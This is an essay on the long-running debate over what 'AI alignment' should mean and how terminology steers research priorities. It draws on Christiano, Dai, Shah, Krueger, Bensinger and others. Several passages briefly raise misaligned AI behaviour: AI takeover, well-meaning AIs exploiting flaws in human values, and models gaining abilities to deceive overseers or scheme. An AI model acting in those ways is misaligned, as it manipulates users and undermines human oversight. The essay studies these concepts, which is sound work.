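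What people work on is weak evidence of what they mean by a word, though. A surgeon who only repairs heart valves can say she works in medicine without thinking that medicine consists of heart valves. When Bensinger explained his own usage in 2024, one of his central examples of alignment research was making an AI too socially dumb to think of deceiving its operators while keeping it superhumanly good at nanotechnology, which limits what the AI can do without changing its goals. He also included research on how neural networks work inside, even if it immediately leads only to a better understanding of the system. He would not necessarily include work on cutting an AI off from outside networks, because that is design of the AI's surroundings. In his count, Christiano would have to treat Bensinger's uses of the word as broad even when the research was about motives.

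### "Beneficial" as an ordinary word

Dai could readily accept "beneficial AI" because the phrase already means roughly what he wanted. In everyday English, "beneficial" describes effects. A drug is beneficial if it does patients good, even though it has no intentions. Most people would not call an AI beneficial if it meant well but caused a disaster. This usage fits Christiano's gloss, "AI that has good consequences", and leaves another word to describe the AI's motives.

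An everyday word like "beneficial" is also hard to restrict to a special meaning. A program that finds tumours on scans is beneficial AI now, and most companies would say the same of their own products. Arbital's definition applies to "sufficiently advanced" machines, but the phrase "beneficial AI" doesn't include that limit, so people who worry mainly about very powerful systems would often have to add it. If Christiano was right that Yudkowsky's frustration may have had something to do with nearer-term concerns, this was probably why.

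Christiano himself doubted that anyone needed a technical term for AI that produces good outcomes. He said that calling it "beneficial AI" just uses "beneficial" in its usual sense, and that it would be weird to have a technical term whose definition a single different word captures exactly. His second point is an objection to the broad use of "alignment", because if "aligned" means no more than "beneficial", people can say "beneficial" and keep "aligned" for something that lacks a word.

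Christiano had been blunter elsewhere under the same post, when Dai asked what to call the broad problem if not "AI alignment". He replied that "everything related to make AI go well" didn't really deserve a word. People could say "AI trajectory change" to distinguish it from speeding AI up, "pro-social AI" to distinguish it from AI as an intellectual curiosity, or just "AI" if they didn't care about those distinctions. For the *de re* reading, he would speak of "alignment" and "value learning" as two things. He acknowledged that this might look like a value judgment to someone who thought those two problems mattered most and belonged under one heading.

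This seems too quick. People need names for fields for reasons mostly unrelated to how hard a phrase is to define. "Public health" is two ordinary words, yet students use it to find the right department and people use it to say what they do for a living. Dai wanted a name like that, which assumed little about which problems would turn out to be important. Bensinger also thinks the broad idea needs a name. Christiano's doubt is a good reason not to turn "beneficial" into jargon, but a field can have a plain name, such as the one he offered.

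### The case against "AI motivation"

Christiano had three complaints about the name "AI motivation". He thought it suggested the study of what motivates AIs, when the job is to build AIs that are motivated to help people. He expected readers to find it aggressively anthropomorphic, as if it treated machines as people. He also thought it was less carefully chosen than "alignment", which he considered quite a good name for this area.

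The complaint that "AI motivation" suggests study rather than engineering is fair. Researchers investigate "consumer motivation", and most people would probably read "AI motivation" the same way. Another reading is possible, since a manager in charge of "staff motivation" is expected to motivate the staff. But "alignment" suggests engineering more clearly, because aligning is something people do to a thing, as when a mechanic aligns a car's wheels.

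Christiano's objection that "motivation" is anthropomorphic is harder to defend. He admitted that "alignment" was only slightly better, and his definition depends on what the AI is "trying" to do, so the idea itself compares the AI to a human mind, whatever name people choose. "Motivation" is arguably the more candid label, because it immediately shows a sceptical reader what the research assumes. But Christiano was thinking about how people would react to the name, and he may well be right about that, since a machine-learning engineer who would dismiss a talk on AI motivation might sit through one on alignment.

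*Why AI alignment would better be renamed into artificial intention research* also proposed naming the field after a mental state, and it had a related problem. It prompted a discussion of what philosophers already mean by such words. One commenter compared two *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* articles, one on intention in the ordinary sense of plans and purposes, and the other on intentionality, which is the philosophical term for a thought's being about something. The word "intentional" appears more than a hundred times in each. The commenter thought "artificial intention" might avoid trouble with philosophers as long as nobody called it "artificial intentionality". "Motivation" has a less confusing related term, but psychologists have long used the word, and their questions about it would carry over to the field.

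### Bensinger's requirement

Christiano explained MIRI's dislike of "beneficial AI" by quoting a message in which Bensinger listed what he wanted from a term. Bensinger wanted the name to keep the focus on "system design and engineering" and the technical or conceptual groundwork it requires. He wanted people to be able to discuss the technical issues without feeling pressure to debate bad actors, the dynamics between groups, or "garden-variety machine ethics and moral philosophy". He thought those subjects carried a high risk of derailing the discussion and draining its energy.

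"Beneficial AI" does badly by this standard. If a researcher says she works on beneficial AI, people will ask whom it benefits and what happens when a dictator gets hold of it. Both are good questions, but they draw attention away from how to design the system. Bensinger's own objection was that people commonly use names like this to include the risk of misuse.

Christiano answered that broad "alignment" has exactly the same problem. Under the Arbital definition, anything that affects the outcomes is relevant, including moral philosophy. He said that all sorts of work that neither he nor MIRI would care about is as relevant to "aligned" AI in the broad sense as it is to "beneficial" AI. The only difference he saw was that people historically associated "alignment" with their own community.

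"Exactly the same" is too strong. Bensinger was asking what a word makes people want to talk about, and Christiano replied with what its definition allows. A word can sound like engineering, as "alignment" does, and still have a very wide definition. A researcher who says at dinner that she works on alignment will probably have to explain it, which gives her a chance to start with the design.

But "alignment" has this advantage only if people understand it narrowly. It keeps moral philosophy out of the conversation when they take it to be about directing a machine toward some goal, whatever the official definition. A writer who wants both the wide definition and the technical focus is relying on readers to forget part of the definition. Christiano has the stronger argument on this point, and the problem is worse for Dai than for Bensinger, because Dai wants readers to remember that the word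 includes moral philosophy.

Bensinger may have wanted a name for an idea that falls between the two that the 2018 proposal names. In a later remark, quoted in a comment on Gil's Effective Altruism Forum post *Don't call it AI alignment*, he calls "AI alignment" a good term for "the technical side of differentially producing good outcomes from AI". That is wider than Christiano's sense because it includes technical work on things other than motives, but narrower than "beneficial AI" because it leaves out law, economics and politics. If "alignment" refers only to the AI's motives, Bensinger has to use "beneficial AI" for this idea, which invites the debates he was trying to avoid.

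### What outsiders hear

Christiano thought that "alignment" correctly evokes the problem of matching an AI's values to people's. To Bensinger, though, an "aligned person" sounds less like someone who wishes him well than someone who will behave in the right ways. When another commenter told him in 2024 that "alignment" was an extremely natural word for really having good intentions, he replied that there were clearer words for that, such as "well-intentioned", "nice" and "benevolent".

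He compared this with how people talk about states. If he hears that Russia and China are aligned, he assumes that this depends largely on their intentions, but also on their circumstances and capabilities. Such alignment can be temporary, and it rarely implies that either state values the other's interests as much as its own. He added that engineers call components "aligned" when they are in the right place relative to each other, which has nothing to do with goals.

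The other commenter still found it incongruous that, under Bensinger's usage, people could call an AI aligned even if it desperately wanted to murder everyone, as long as they had made sure it couldn't get away with it. Someone replied that this sounded like many political alliances, but acknowledged that all such analogies are flawed.

The comparison with states shows that ordinary speakers can use "aligned" without meaning goodwill, but it gives less support to the broad definition. People would still call two states aligned if they did terrible things together, because the word describes how one party will behave towards another and leaves open whether the result is good. The grammar supports this reading. A state is aligned *with* another state, and Christiano's AI is aligned *with* its operator, but it is hard to say what an AI is aligned with if the word only means that things turn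 out well. Usage in geopolitics therefore counts against requiring good motives, but at least as much against treating "aligned" as another word for "beneficial".

Gil, who is not an AI researcher, says they had never seen a debate about the term "AI alignment". The phrase had always bothered Gil, who thought the real issue was keeping AI under control. Gil ran a Twitter poll to illustrate this. Judging by Gil's conclusion, the question was whether people would want an AI aligned exclusively to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. Of those who gave an answer, about 30% voted yes and 70% no.

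Gil guessed that more than two-thirds of the respondents came from the effective altruism and rationality communities. In a 2019 survey, 70% of effective altruists identified as utilitarian. If two-thirds of the voters were effective altruists and the survey figure held for them, about 47% of all voters would be utilitarians. Even if every yes vote came from that group, more than a third of its members would have voted no. Gil estimated, more cautiously, that no votes came from over 25% of the respondents who mostly accept hedonic total utilitarianism, a version that counts only pleasure and suffering and adds them up across everyone.

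Gil concluded that you can't just give an AI a moral theory to follow if many people who believe that theory don't want an AI to follow it exclusively. That may be right, but it is a finding about utilitarians and doesn't test what anyone takes "alignment" to mean, since a person could vote no whichever of the disputed definitions they held. The sample was also self-selected, Gil had to guess who was in it, and most of the voters were probably not outsiders.

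The post and its replies are better evidence than the poll. Gil took "alignment" to mean giving an AI an ethical theory or human values to optimise, and regarded "the intent of the designer" as a less common definition. One reader objected that human values had produced war and slavery, so an AI aligned to them might not be good. Another called an image generator "misaligned" if it draws a hand with the wrong number of fingers, because the user cares about the number and the system doesn't know this. Christiano would class that as a gap in knowledge. Gil and the first reader understood "alignment" in roughly Russell's sense, as a match between an AI and human values, while the second reader counted any failure to do what the system was meant to do as misalignment.

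## How a definition steers research priorities

Dai worried that readers would misunderstand the narrow sense of "alignment", but he also worried about readers who understood it. Suppose a student hears that AI alignment is the most urgent problem in the field and looks up Christiano's definition. She finds that it excludes helping people understand their own values, which falls under what Shah calls competence. Although nobody has told her that this problem can wait, she could easily conclude that it can, especially since "competence" sounds like something AI companies will supply anyway.

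Dai thought that leaving such problems out of alignment carried an "implicit or explicit implication" that they mattered less. The implication was sometimes explicit. The first of Christiano's two reasons for disliking broader definitions is that they include many subproblems he thinks are much less urgent. The first advantage Shah lists for the split is that it puts the major, urgent difficulty in a single subproblem.

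Dai said that using the term "alignment" made him feel he was implicitly agreeing with Christiano about which subproblems should come first, even when it was clear that he was using Christiano's definition. A more careful definition would therefore not have satisfied him. A writer who feels this way has to avoid the term or keep adding that other things matter too.

### Value corruption

Dai's main example was value corruption by AIs that mean well, and in the thread he quoted a draft post that explains how it might happen. Machine-learning systems often fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit quirks in what they have learned. They also tend to fail under distributional shift, when situations differ from those in their training. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar weaknesses. Two of the dangers he listed, sudden power and irresistible new pleasures,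 would put people in situations where they could no longer make sensible moral judgments.

An AI might also find the weak points without looking for them. Suppose it searches millions of possible futures for the one its user would rate highest. Some futures will score well because they are good, and others because of a flaw in the user's judgment. The more futures the AI considers, the more of the second kind it is likely to find. Dai described this as, in effect, a search for adversarial examples on people's value functions. The AI could do this while sincerely trying to make the world better for its user, so it would still be aligned in Christiano's sense.

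Dai accepted that people would invent new addictions without AI, but he worried that AI would by default speed up such inventions more than it sped up people's understanding of how to handle them safely. Christiano agreed that the problem was real. He thought it was technically even further from alignment than other AI safety problems were, so people should study it separately and give it a separate name. He was also more comfortable leaving it out of "alignment" because he thought important versions of it would exist with or without AI, which made it one of many issues that AI merely affects.

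They also disagreed about how to describe the problem, and Dai again thought the wording affected how serious it looked. Christiano would normally say that society's values will change over time and that people have preferences about how they change. Dai objected that this assumes there are no moral facts to be wrong about. He pointed out that mathematicians would say they want true beliefs, not that they have preferences about how their beliefs evolve. If people can be wrong about their values in the same way, an AI that follows their preferences may not be enough. Dai also argued that Christiano's wording makes failure sound milder, because whatever values people end up with are still theirs.

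Christiano did not think his version made the problem any easier. He avoided the word "corruption" because people took it to mean that the speaker wanted values to stay fixed, and because it suggests a clearer line between good and bad change than anyone can draw. A commenter on *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* made the related point that what counts as corruption under one ethical system counts as improvement under another. The same commenter thought AIs would find it increasingly hard to work out what people would have valued if AIs had never existed, because AIs and people would influence each other so much. This would make the problem harder to solve, but it gives no reason to think the problem is small.

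### Would a well-motivated AI help with the rest?

Shah defended the ranking by saying that an AI with good motives would help with the remaining problems. He thought it would probably be easy to get such an AI to realise that it should help people understand their values, and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. If so, researchers who solved motivation first would have the AI's help with everything else, while starting with human values would bring no such help with motivation. He was less optimistic about defending people's values against manipulation by other AIs, because the defending AI would have to become very competent quickly. But he thought that problem was further away and therefore less urgent.

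Dai replied that getting the AI to realise it should help was the easy part, and that actually helping seemed much harder. He also doubted that an AI could avoid irreversible, high-impact actions before it knew what people valued, because what counts as high-impact depends on those values. He gave the example of a negative utilitarian, someone whose overriding aim is to reduce suffering, who might think they should spend all their money on preventing space colonisation and that any other use of it would be an irreversible loss. An AI that is very unsure of its user's values could find nearly every action forbidden.

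Alex Turner, who was working on ways to make AIs limit their own impact, disagreed with this last step. His method penalises an AI for changing how well it could achieve various goals, and he said it produced the desired behaviour even when those goals were simple or random. If so, an AI could be cautious without knowing its user's true values. His experimental results were unpublished at the time, and his reply does not address Dai's first point, that helping people with philosophy is hard.

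In a later, longer answer, Shah said he thought humanity would eventually have to solve what Dai called metaphilosophy, the question of how to do philosophy well. If an AI's operators agreed that this was necessary, he thought things would probably go well, because people who no longer had to worry about food or disease could deliberate for a long time with help from a well-motivated AI. If the operators did not agree, he was very pessimistic about the AI taking up the question by itself.

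Dai thought this left too much to the operators. He compared humans to a badly designed AI that is full of security holes and has passed its safety tests only in a very narrow range of situations. Asking them to approve the plans of something much more powerful, he argued, could itself be dangerous. Shah proposed gradually expanding what the AI does and having people deliberate at length before approving anything with large effects. To the extent that he saw a problem, he wanted to solve it by means other than technical research, such as persuading everyone to be cautious.

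Dai asked why the same reasoning didn't make AI motivation less urgent, since people could coordinate to delay AI until they had solved it. Shah replied that delaying AI meant interfering with something already under way, whereas people were just starting to debate how to use advanced AI. He also thought people find it easier to give up a future benefit when another is coming. For example, they might put off colonising space if automation was about to give them lives of leisure. Dai then asked whether coordination would have been a good reason to ignore alignment when AI was new. This was a strong reply, because people did not stop AI then either. Shah had said that he found his reasons by looking for what lay behind an intuition, and that he would not be surprised if someone talked him out of them.

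When Shah explained that he was ruling out only technical research, Dai asked him to say so more clearly in future, to avoid discouraging people from working on the problem more than he intended. A reader could easily have mistaken Shah's view about which methods would work for a view about whether the problem mattered.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, which separates alignment from what its author calls moral achievement, casts more doubt on Shah's optimistic case. The author predicts that people who have aligned AIs will use them mostly to increase their own consumption, citing 2019 data in which gifts and charity made up 3.1% of American household spending. Aligned AI would in effect make people much richer, and the author notes that people are already many times richer than their ancestors without having become saints. Most people eat meat, though many privately dislike the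 suffering it causes. The author thinks people might also accept the suffering of AIs if AIs that can suffer were more productive, and therefore regards the moral value of alignment as uncertain and possibly negative.

One reader suspected that selfish wants would be fairly easy to satisfy once everyone was very rich, so moral aims would eventually direct most spending. The author thought this was unclear. A household budget from 2019 is weak evidence about people with vastly more money, but it supports one part of Dai's case, that people may never ask an AI to help them examine their values, even if it is willing to. Christiano made a similar point in 2018, observing that most people don't care about preventing their values from drifting.

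The essay's author says the prediction does not depend on what anyone calls "alignment". A commenter related it to research priorities by imagining a library with the answer to every alignment problem. In this analogy, the essay is about visitors who borrow the book on getting rich and leave the one on doing good. The commenter worried more that researchers would write many books on getting AIs to make things without taking over the world, and few on using AI for moral reflection. Another reader's paper for an April 2023 conference listed some of the missing subjects, arguing that AIs aligned to users' tasks would not by themselves bring about moral progress, prevent catastrophic conflict, or protect wild animals and digital minds.

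### What the estimates measure

Christiano said his reason for ranking alignment higher was "entirely quantitative", and he offered some rough figures. He put the chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 "subjective years" at more than one in three. In those scenarios, he guessed, failures of alignment would destroy about 20% of the total value of the future. Taking the chance as exactly one in three, the expected loss is

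$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 20\% \approx 6.7\%$$

over the 20 years, or about 0.3% a year. He thought that influencing society's values in other ways was perhaps ten times less cost-effective than working on alignment.

Dai, by contrast, thought the risk of well-motivated AIs corrupting human values was comparable to the risk from badly motivated AIs. He put each above 20% if superhuman AI arrived within those 20 subjective years.

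He later asked how Christiano could expect "only 2% loss" from value corruption while also believing that most people had no interest in preventing it. Christiano had not given that figure. Dai seems to have reached it by dividing 20% by ten, and Christiano corrected him: the factor of ten was about cost-effectiveness, not the total value at risk. The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let $L$ be the share of the future's value that a problem threatens to destroy, and $r$ the fraction of that loss that one more researcher could prevent. The benefit of adding a researcher is then

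$$B = L \times r$$

Christiano's factor of ten compares the two values of $B$. Dai's 2% follows only if $r$ is the same for both problems. If research on values is ten times less effective, each problem could threaten 20% of the future and Christiano's factor of ten would still be right. Christiano suggested that $r$ might be low for research on values, since work on preventing drift achieves less if few people want to use it. Dai thought the reverse might be true, because if users don't care how their values change, AI designers have more influence over the change, and a few designers would be easier to persuade than all of their users.

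In a separate discussion about persuasion by AI, a commenter estimated that alignment failures were 100 times more likely than AI persuasion to cause an existential catastrophe, assuming that nobody concerned with the long-term future intervened. Unlike Christiano's factor of ten, this ratio compares risks, so the two figures are not comparable.

Dai and Christiano nearly agreed about how many people should work on each problem. Dai guessed that about 20 researchers were working full time, mostly on AI motivation, and knew of none working on value corruption. His rule of thumb was that a risk ten times bigger should have about ten times as many people working on it. By that rule, two people should be working on value corruption even if it were a tenth as big a risk as AI motivation. Christiano thought this was roughly right, with some adjustment for how tractable each problem was, and said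 he would be happy with about ten people on motivation for each one on values.

He also observed that someone can call one problem more urgent than another and still recommend that ten people work on the first and one on the second, or even that the next person join the second. This is a reasonable use of "urgent", but a student choosing a career may not hear it that way. She has one career, and if every student in her position chooses the more urgent problem, nobody will work on the other.

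A problem with an established name can also have an advantage in argument, as the thread shows. When Dai said he wasn't sure how to argue for his estimate, Christiano asked for a positive case and laid out the case for alignment in four steps that people had already developed. Christiano then had to sketch the case for value corruption himself. In his version, human values might be so sensitive to their surroundings that one generation's changes could halve the value of the future. There might be a 50% chance that AI would speed up such changes far more than it sped up understanding of how to prevent them. Improving that understanding in advance would then matter a great deal.

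Christiano pointed out that this story depends on several things being true at once, and he thought people already had a fair idea of how to prevent drift in well-controlled situations. In the extreme case, people could isolate someone from the world, perhaps in cold storage, to reflect at their own pace and take control of their resources later. Dai had earlier given reasons why such schemes weren't fully satisfactory, but Christiano didn't think those reasons were probable enough to change his estimate.

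### Christiano's concession

Christiano agreed with Dai that it was bad to use "a definitional move" to raise or lower the priority of research without saying so, and wrote that he shouldn't have given lesser urgency as a reason for disliking the broad definition. He also said it wasn't obvious that alignment was a higher priority than the problems Dai had in mind, or than other aspects of safety. He granted that choosing a definition for "alignment" was "a bit loaded" because the word already had inertia, and that someone could object for that reason even if they found the distinction useful.

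He still wanted a separate category because he thought these were different problems that called for different kinds of work, and that people could reasonably disagree about which mattered more. He wanted to discuss them separately, try to solve them separately and compare their value. This is a good argument for keeping the distinction, because people need to be able to refer to work on motives and work on human values separately to compare them. It doesn't show that the narrower category has to be called "alignment", though, and Dai had already proposed another name.

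Elsewhere in the thread, Christiano conceded less. He promised to soften the post, but then added that its language basically reflected what he meant. The broad definition seemed worse to him because it contained "tons of stuff that is lower priority", whereas the narrow one covered a single high-priority problem. This is close to the reason he had said he shouldn't have given, and the sentence about urgency remains in the LessWrong copy of his post. He also said that he would be happy to fund work on value corruption, and that it was a leading candidate for his own work if he came to find alignment unappealing.

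Shah was willing to keep his split between motivation and competence and drop the suggestion that only motivation was urgent. But he suspected that the split and the suggestion would be quite hard to separate by then.

### The opposite remedy

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, shared much of Dai's concern but reached the opposite conclusion. In a 2023 post, he argued that people should use "AI alignment" only for intent alignment. He objected to using it as a new name for AI existential safety, the effort to reduce the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. He thought that calling the whole effort "alignment" would lead people to see intent alignment as the only way to make AI safer.

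He gave four reasons for distinguishing the two. A moderate improvement in intent alignment might mainly increase demand for AI, which could cancel much of the benefit. Even perfect intent alignment might not be enough, because people could do terrible things with the power it gave them. If everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow, he wrote, the world might end by noon. Governments and companies can also reduce the risk through regulation and coordination. And some technical work, such as finding better ways to check whether a system is aligned, makes AI safer without changing what any system is trying to do.

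Dai and Krueger both want people to notice the problems that intent alignment leaves unsolved, but they expect readers to make different mistakes. Dai expects readers who pay close attention to definitions to take value corruption less seriously if "alignment" excludes it, because they respect the word. A broader definition would help these readers by including value corruption among the problems of alignment.

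Krueger thinks readers pay little attention to how a writer defines "alignment". They take it to mean getting an AI to do what people want, and when a whole community says that it works on alignment, they assume this is all that safety requires. A broader definition doesn't help because readers don't absorb it. Krueger would have the community describe its purpose with another word, so that readers can see alignment is only part of it.

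If people keep the broad definition, Krueger's reader will still understand "alignment" in the narrow sense. If they adopt the narrow definition, Dai's reader may treat everything under the new broad name as secondary, because "alignment" still has the prestige. Some readers probably make both mistakes, and redefining "alignment" in either direction would not help them much. They need a broad name that they respect as much as "alignment". Dai could therefore accept the 2018 proposal without giving up his objection. The proposal would make "alignment" narrow, but if everyone switched, value corruption would belong to a recognised field called "beneficial AI" instead of being left over from another field.

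A reader of the moral-achievement essay gave another reason to define "alignment" broadly, which was to help AI companies remember that their obligations go beyond making AI do what people want. This assumes that a company that says it works on alignment will feel bound by the word's broadest meaning. The company could just as easily choose the meaning that is easiest to satisfy and still take credit for meeting the broader ones.

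### Who counts as an expert

Names may also affect who has a say in policy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a field's boundaries shape what its members read, whom they work with and how they judge each other's research. Those boundaries also help determine which researchers count as experts and take part in political discussions about AI. These effects grow stronger as a field acquires its own journals, conferences and funding bodies.

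Harding and Kirk-Giannini write about the term "AI safety", not "alignment". They think it should cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and that many researchers would accept this definition if asked. But in practice, people in the field often talk as if safety were mainly about catastrophes caused by future systems, which pushes research on bias, privacy and misinformation to the edge of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want policymakers who consult experts on AI safety to hear from people who study these harms too, and they want funders to judge each project on its merits.

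Their argument supports Dai's claim that a narrow concept can push good work aside, but counts against Krueger's remedy. They explicitly object to any separate discipline for existential risks from advanced AI alone, whatever its name. A reader who learned from Krueger that alignment is only part of existential safety might still think that discrimination by a hiring program belongs to a different field.

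By their own account, their definition of safety also often excludes work on whether those who use AI have legitimate power and work on using AI to help people flourish, because neither is mainly about reducing harm. "Beneficial AI" would include both. A wider definition would still exclude some work, though, and a very wide one may give a funder little guidance about what to pay for first.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini claim only that a concept could do harm indirectly, by influencing decisions about which research to support and whose advice to take. Their practical case for changing the current concept depends on two conditions. The neglected research has to be capable of reducing harm, and the concept has to be one of the reasons people neglect it. They support the second condition with quotations from researchers and organisations describing the field. These are good evidence of how people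 talk, but they don't measure how much the talk changes what people fund or study.

Dai and Krueger did not measure the effect either. Krueger wrote that in his experience the loose use of "alignment" led to incorrect reasoning. Dai's estimate of 20 researchers to none is weak evidence that the narrow definition caused the imbalance. That definition was only months old, so few people could have chosen a research topic because of it. The broad definition was older, and as far as Dai knew it had not led anyone to work full time on value corruption. A fairer test would give different definitions to newcomers who had not yet chosen a topic and compare the topics they chose.

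## Whether a broad term can be precise

Before choosing a topic, the newcomers in such a test would have to work out which topics their definition covered. In comments under Krueger's 2023 post, Christiano argued that the broad definition covers nearly every topic. He was objecting to Yudkowsky's version on Arbital, which he called "extremely bad".

Christiano wrote that under this definition, all research on AI ethics counts as alignment if it does in fact help future AI turn out well. Research that makes AI more capable counts too, if that raises the odds of a good outcome. The definition extends beyond safety, because getting more of the benefits of AI is also a good outcome. It also includes changing how people build AI to spread the gains more fairly, if you think that distribution matters to the value of the future, a view he considered very reasonable.

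A long list isn't an objection by itself, since medicine covers a great deal too. The argument also relies on the fact that people disagree about what makes AI turn out well, and that many of those who work on AI believe their own work helps. A kidney specialist will agree that he isn't working on the heart. But to tell a capability researcher that she isn't working on good outcomes, you first have to win an argument about whether her work does any good. Christiano concluded that pretty much everyone would think their work counted as alignment. He added that people who define the word this way can't complain when others use it for anything at all. Yet in almost all the arguments he saw over the definition, people, including Yudkowsky, were objecting that others used the word too broadly.

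Christiano's examples and his conclusion use slightly different tests. In the examples, work belongs to the field if it really helps. That test has a definite answer, but nobody knows it yet. If a company's capability research ended in catastrophe, it would not count as alignment work. His conclusion instead counts work as part of the field if the people doing it think it helps. Anyone can apply that test today, and nearly everyone will pass. Neither test is much help to a funder choosing between projects this year.

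Yudkowsky's wording does exclude some work. It is about how to develop machines, so an economist who designs a tax on AI profits isn't working on alignment, even if the tax does a lot of good. Capability research is harder to exclude, especially if you accept Yudkowsky's comparison with bridges.

Another drawback of a broad term is that it groups together problems that need separate arguments. Christiano made this point in 2018, when Dai asked him what a broader definition would add. His partial list of additional problems began with the worry that AI might advance physical technology faster than diplomacy or philosophy. AI might also favour groups that can state their values explicitly, make it easier to manipulate a society, or give a small group enough power to destroy the world. Christiano thought these were fine problems to work on, but that anyone who called them important needed a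 separate argument. His main argument for alignment was that failure would have predictable and very bad consequences in the short term, and that the problem looked tractable. He didn't think this argument extended to the other problems, but a reader who sees one name for them all may assume that it does.

### Moving the problem to another word

Christiano's argument also applies to the broad term he prefers. If "beneficial AI" means AI that has good consequences, people will disagree about what it covers for the same reason. The term is even broader than Arbital's definition, because it also includes simple systems and the economist's tax. The 2018 proposal would therefore move the vagueness from "alignment" to "beneficial".

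Using the word "beneficial" still helps because it prompts people to ask who benefits, whereas "alignment" can sound like a technical property that somebody has already settled.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, cite a review which found that roughly half of the published frameworks for ethical AI did not mention benefit. Those that did often described it in broad terms, and some counted the developers' profits as a benefit. London and Heidari point out that, if profits count, a product can be beneficial even if it doesn't work. They find the Asilomar AI Principles more ambitious. These guidelines from 2017 call for "beneficial intelligence" and for empowering as many people as possible, but London and Heidari observe that it isn't always clear who is to be empowered, or how.

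### What a field's name has to do

Dai did not think breadth was a fault, because he wanted the broad name to assume little about which problems would turn out to matter. A sharp boundary would have to rely on current guesses about that. When Christiano defended a category that held a single high-priority problem, Dai asked why it wouldn't be even better to have a broad term as well.

Using separate names avoids the drawback that Christiano described in 2018, because people can still use the narrow name when they argue for work on the urgent problem. It doesn't stop people from claiming that their own problems belong under the broad name, since almost any problem might be urgent. Those claims would hardly matter if the broad name were only a label, but Dai worries about neglected problems, so he has a reason to want people to respect the broad name as much as they now respect "alignment".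 That respect would give everyone more reason to claim the name.

Bensinger defended the broad concept, which he calls outcome alignment, on different grounds. In 2024 he wrote that it mattered more to "keep our eye on the ball" than to define a crisp technical concept. He meant that researchers should think about the outcomes they want and how to get them, because a crisp concept is at best a loose proxy for those outcomes. He thought this had become more important because superintelligence had begun to seem nearer and public concern had grown. With the public more concerned, researchers had less need for a neatly defined concept to persuade people and more need to direct talent to the most important problems.

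Bensinger's warning is sensible, because a team can solve a well-defined problem and then discover it was the wrong one. But as Christiano pointed out, two researchers can both focus on the outcome and still disagree about what will produce it. Bensinger's everyday usage is more practical than his defence of the concept. He typically uses "alignment research" for AI research aimed at making it possible to do ambitious things safely with sufficiently capable AI. Limiting the term to AI research excludes the economist, which fits his wish to focus on design. Because the definition depends on the work's aim, people can also apply it without knowing whether the work will succeed. A company could still claim to have the right aim, but outsiders can at least compare its claims with its actions.

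In February 2024 the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit that wants AI to serve human autonomy and flourishing, published an essay against the idea that there is a single alignment problem. Peli Grietzer wrote it, drawing on internal writing by Tushita Jha, and listed six problems that at least some people call "the alignment problem":

- avoiding a takeover by AI agents that have come to pursue aims of their own
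- making the way an AI processes information intelligible to people
- making AI good at solving problems as its user or designer specifies them
- ensuring that AI enhances human agency and doesn't erode it
- getting advanced AI agents to learn a human utility function
- ensuring that AI leads to desirable outcomes for whole systems and over the long term

Grietzer argues that anyone who puts one of these at the centre is relying on a theory of how it relates to the others, and that the word "alignment" hides that theory. For example, many mainstream researchers count making a system more reliable as alignment work, but researchers who fear a takeover often dismiss such work as capability research with a safety label. Each side ought to explain how it thinks reliability affects the risk of takeover, but people arguing over who may use the word can easily skip this.

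The essay's main target is a theory that Grietzer calls the Berkeley model, after a research group at the University of California. Under this theory, an advanced AI either has a human utility function or wants to take over or eliminate humanity, so teaching an AI human values would solve the other problems as well. Grietzer replies that people care about and help their friends without knowing everything their friends value. An AI could also understand human values without caring about them.

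Even the six problems are only roughly separated. particlemania, an account that answered questions about the essay on the AI Alignment Forum, called them "very rough attempts at demarcating research tastes". When asked how avoiding takeover differs from protecting human agency, particlemania gave the example of AIs that keep people happy but leave them no autonomy. Someone thinking only about takeover could work towards that outcome.

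Another commenter defended the broad label by comparing it with "ethics". Someone who studies ethics might be working out a system for allocating donated organs, recording a community's moral beliefs, or asking whether moral claims can be true, but "ethics" is still much more specific than "philosophy". The commenter thought "AI alignment" was rather narrow by comparison. In reply, a defender of the essay agreed that a name for the whole family of problems would be good, but objected that people were talking past each other, citing a machine-learning workshop where "alignment" mostly meant reliability at tasks.

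The comparison works as long as "ethics" is the name of a subject. People need to be more precise when they claim that something is "ethical". An investment fund that calls itself ethical has to say which companies it won't buy, or its customers can't tell whether it has kept its word. "Alignment" has the same two uses, since people work on alignment and also report that a system is aligned. The name of a field only has to be precise enough to help people find the right journals and colleagues, while a reported result has to be precise enough for someone else to check.

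Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, developed the essay's list into a fuller argument about results. They write that alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word should say what they are aligning and with what. They describe three ideals: that an AI reliably does the tasks people give it, that it doesn't worsen harmful trends in society, and that it doesn't optimise for undesirable effects in the world, as an AI that took over would. These ideals can conflict. For example, training a model to make fewer false statements should reduce misinformation, but it may also improve the model's understanding of its own situation, which would help it deceive the people overseeing it.

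Conflicts among the three don't rule out a single ideal that unifies them, although Jha and colleagues conclude that they do. A car designer trades weight against crash protection, but she cares about both because she wants a good car. Someone who wants AI to have good outcomes can weigh fewer falsehoods against a higher risk of takeover in the same way. The conflicts do show that nobody should report a model as "more aligned" without saying in what respect. Jha and colleagues point to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which made things up more often than GPT-4.5 did, and they note that a model can get worse in this way while its mathematics scores improve. They also propose measuring how often work that reduces false statements increases the abilities a model would need for scheming, a question researchers can't state if they use "alignment" both for reducing false statements and for preventing scheming.

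### Whether the narrow definition is precise

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano called his own narrow definition of alignment "extremely imprecise". He expected it to correspond to some more precise concept, but thought this might not become clear until researchers had made significant progress. People who want to reserve "alignment" for the narrow problem often assume that it is the well-defined one, but a commenter on *“AI Alignment” is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* doubted that "relatively well-defined technical problem" was the right description.

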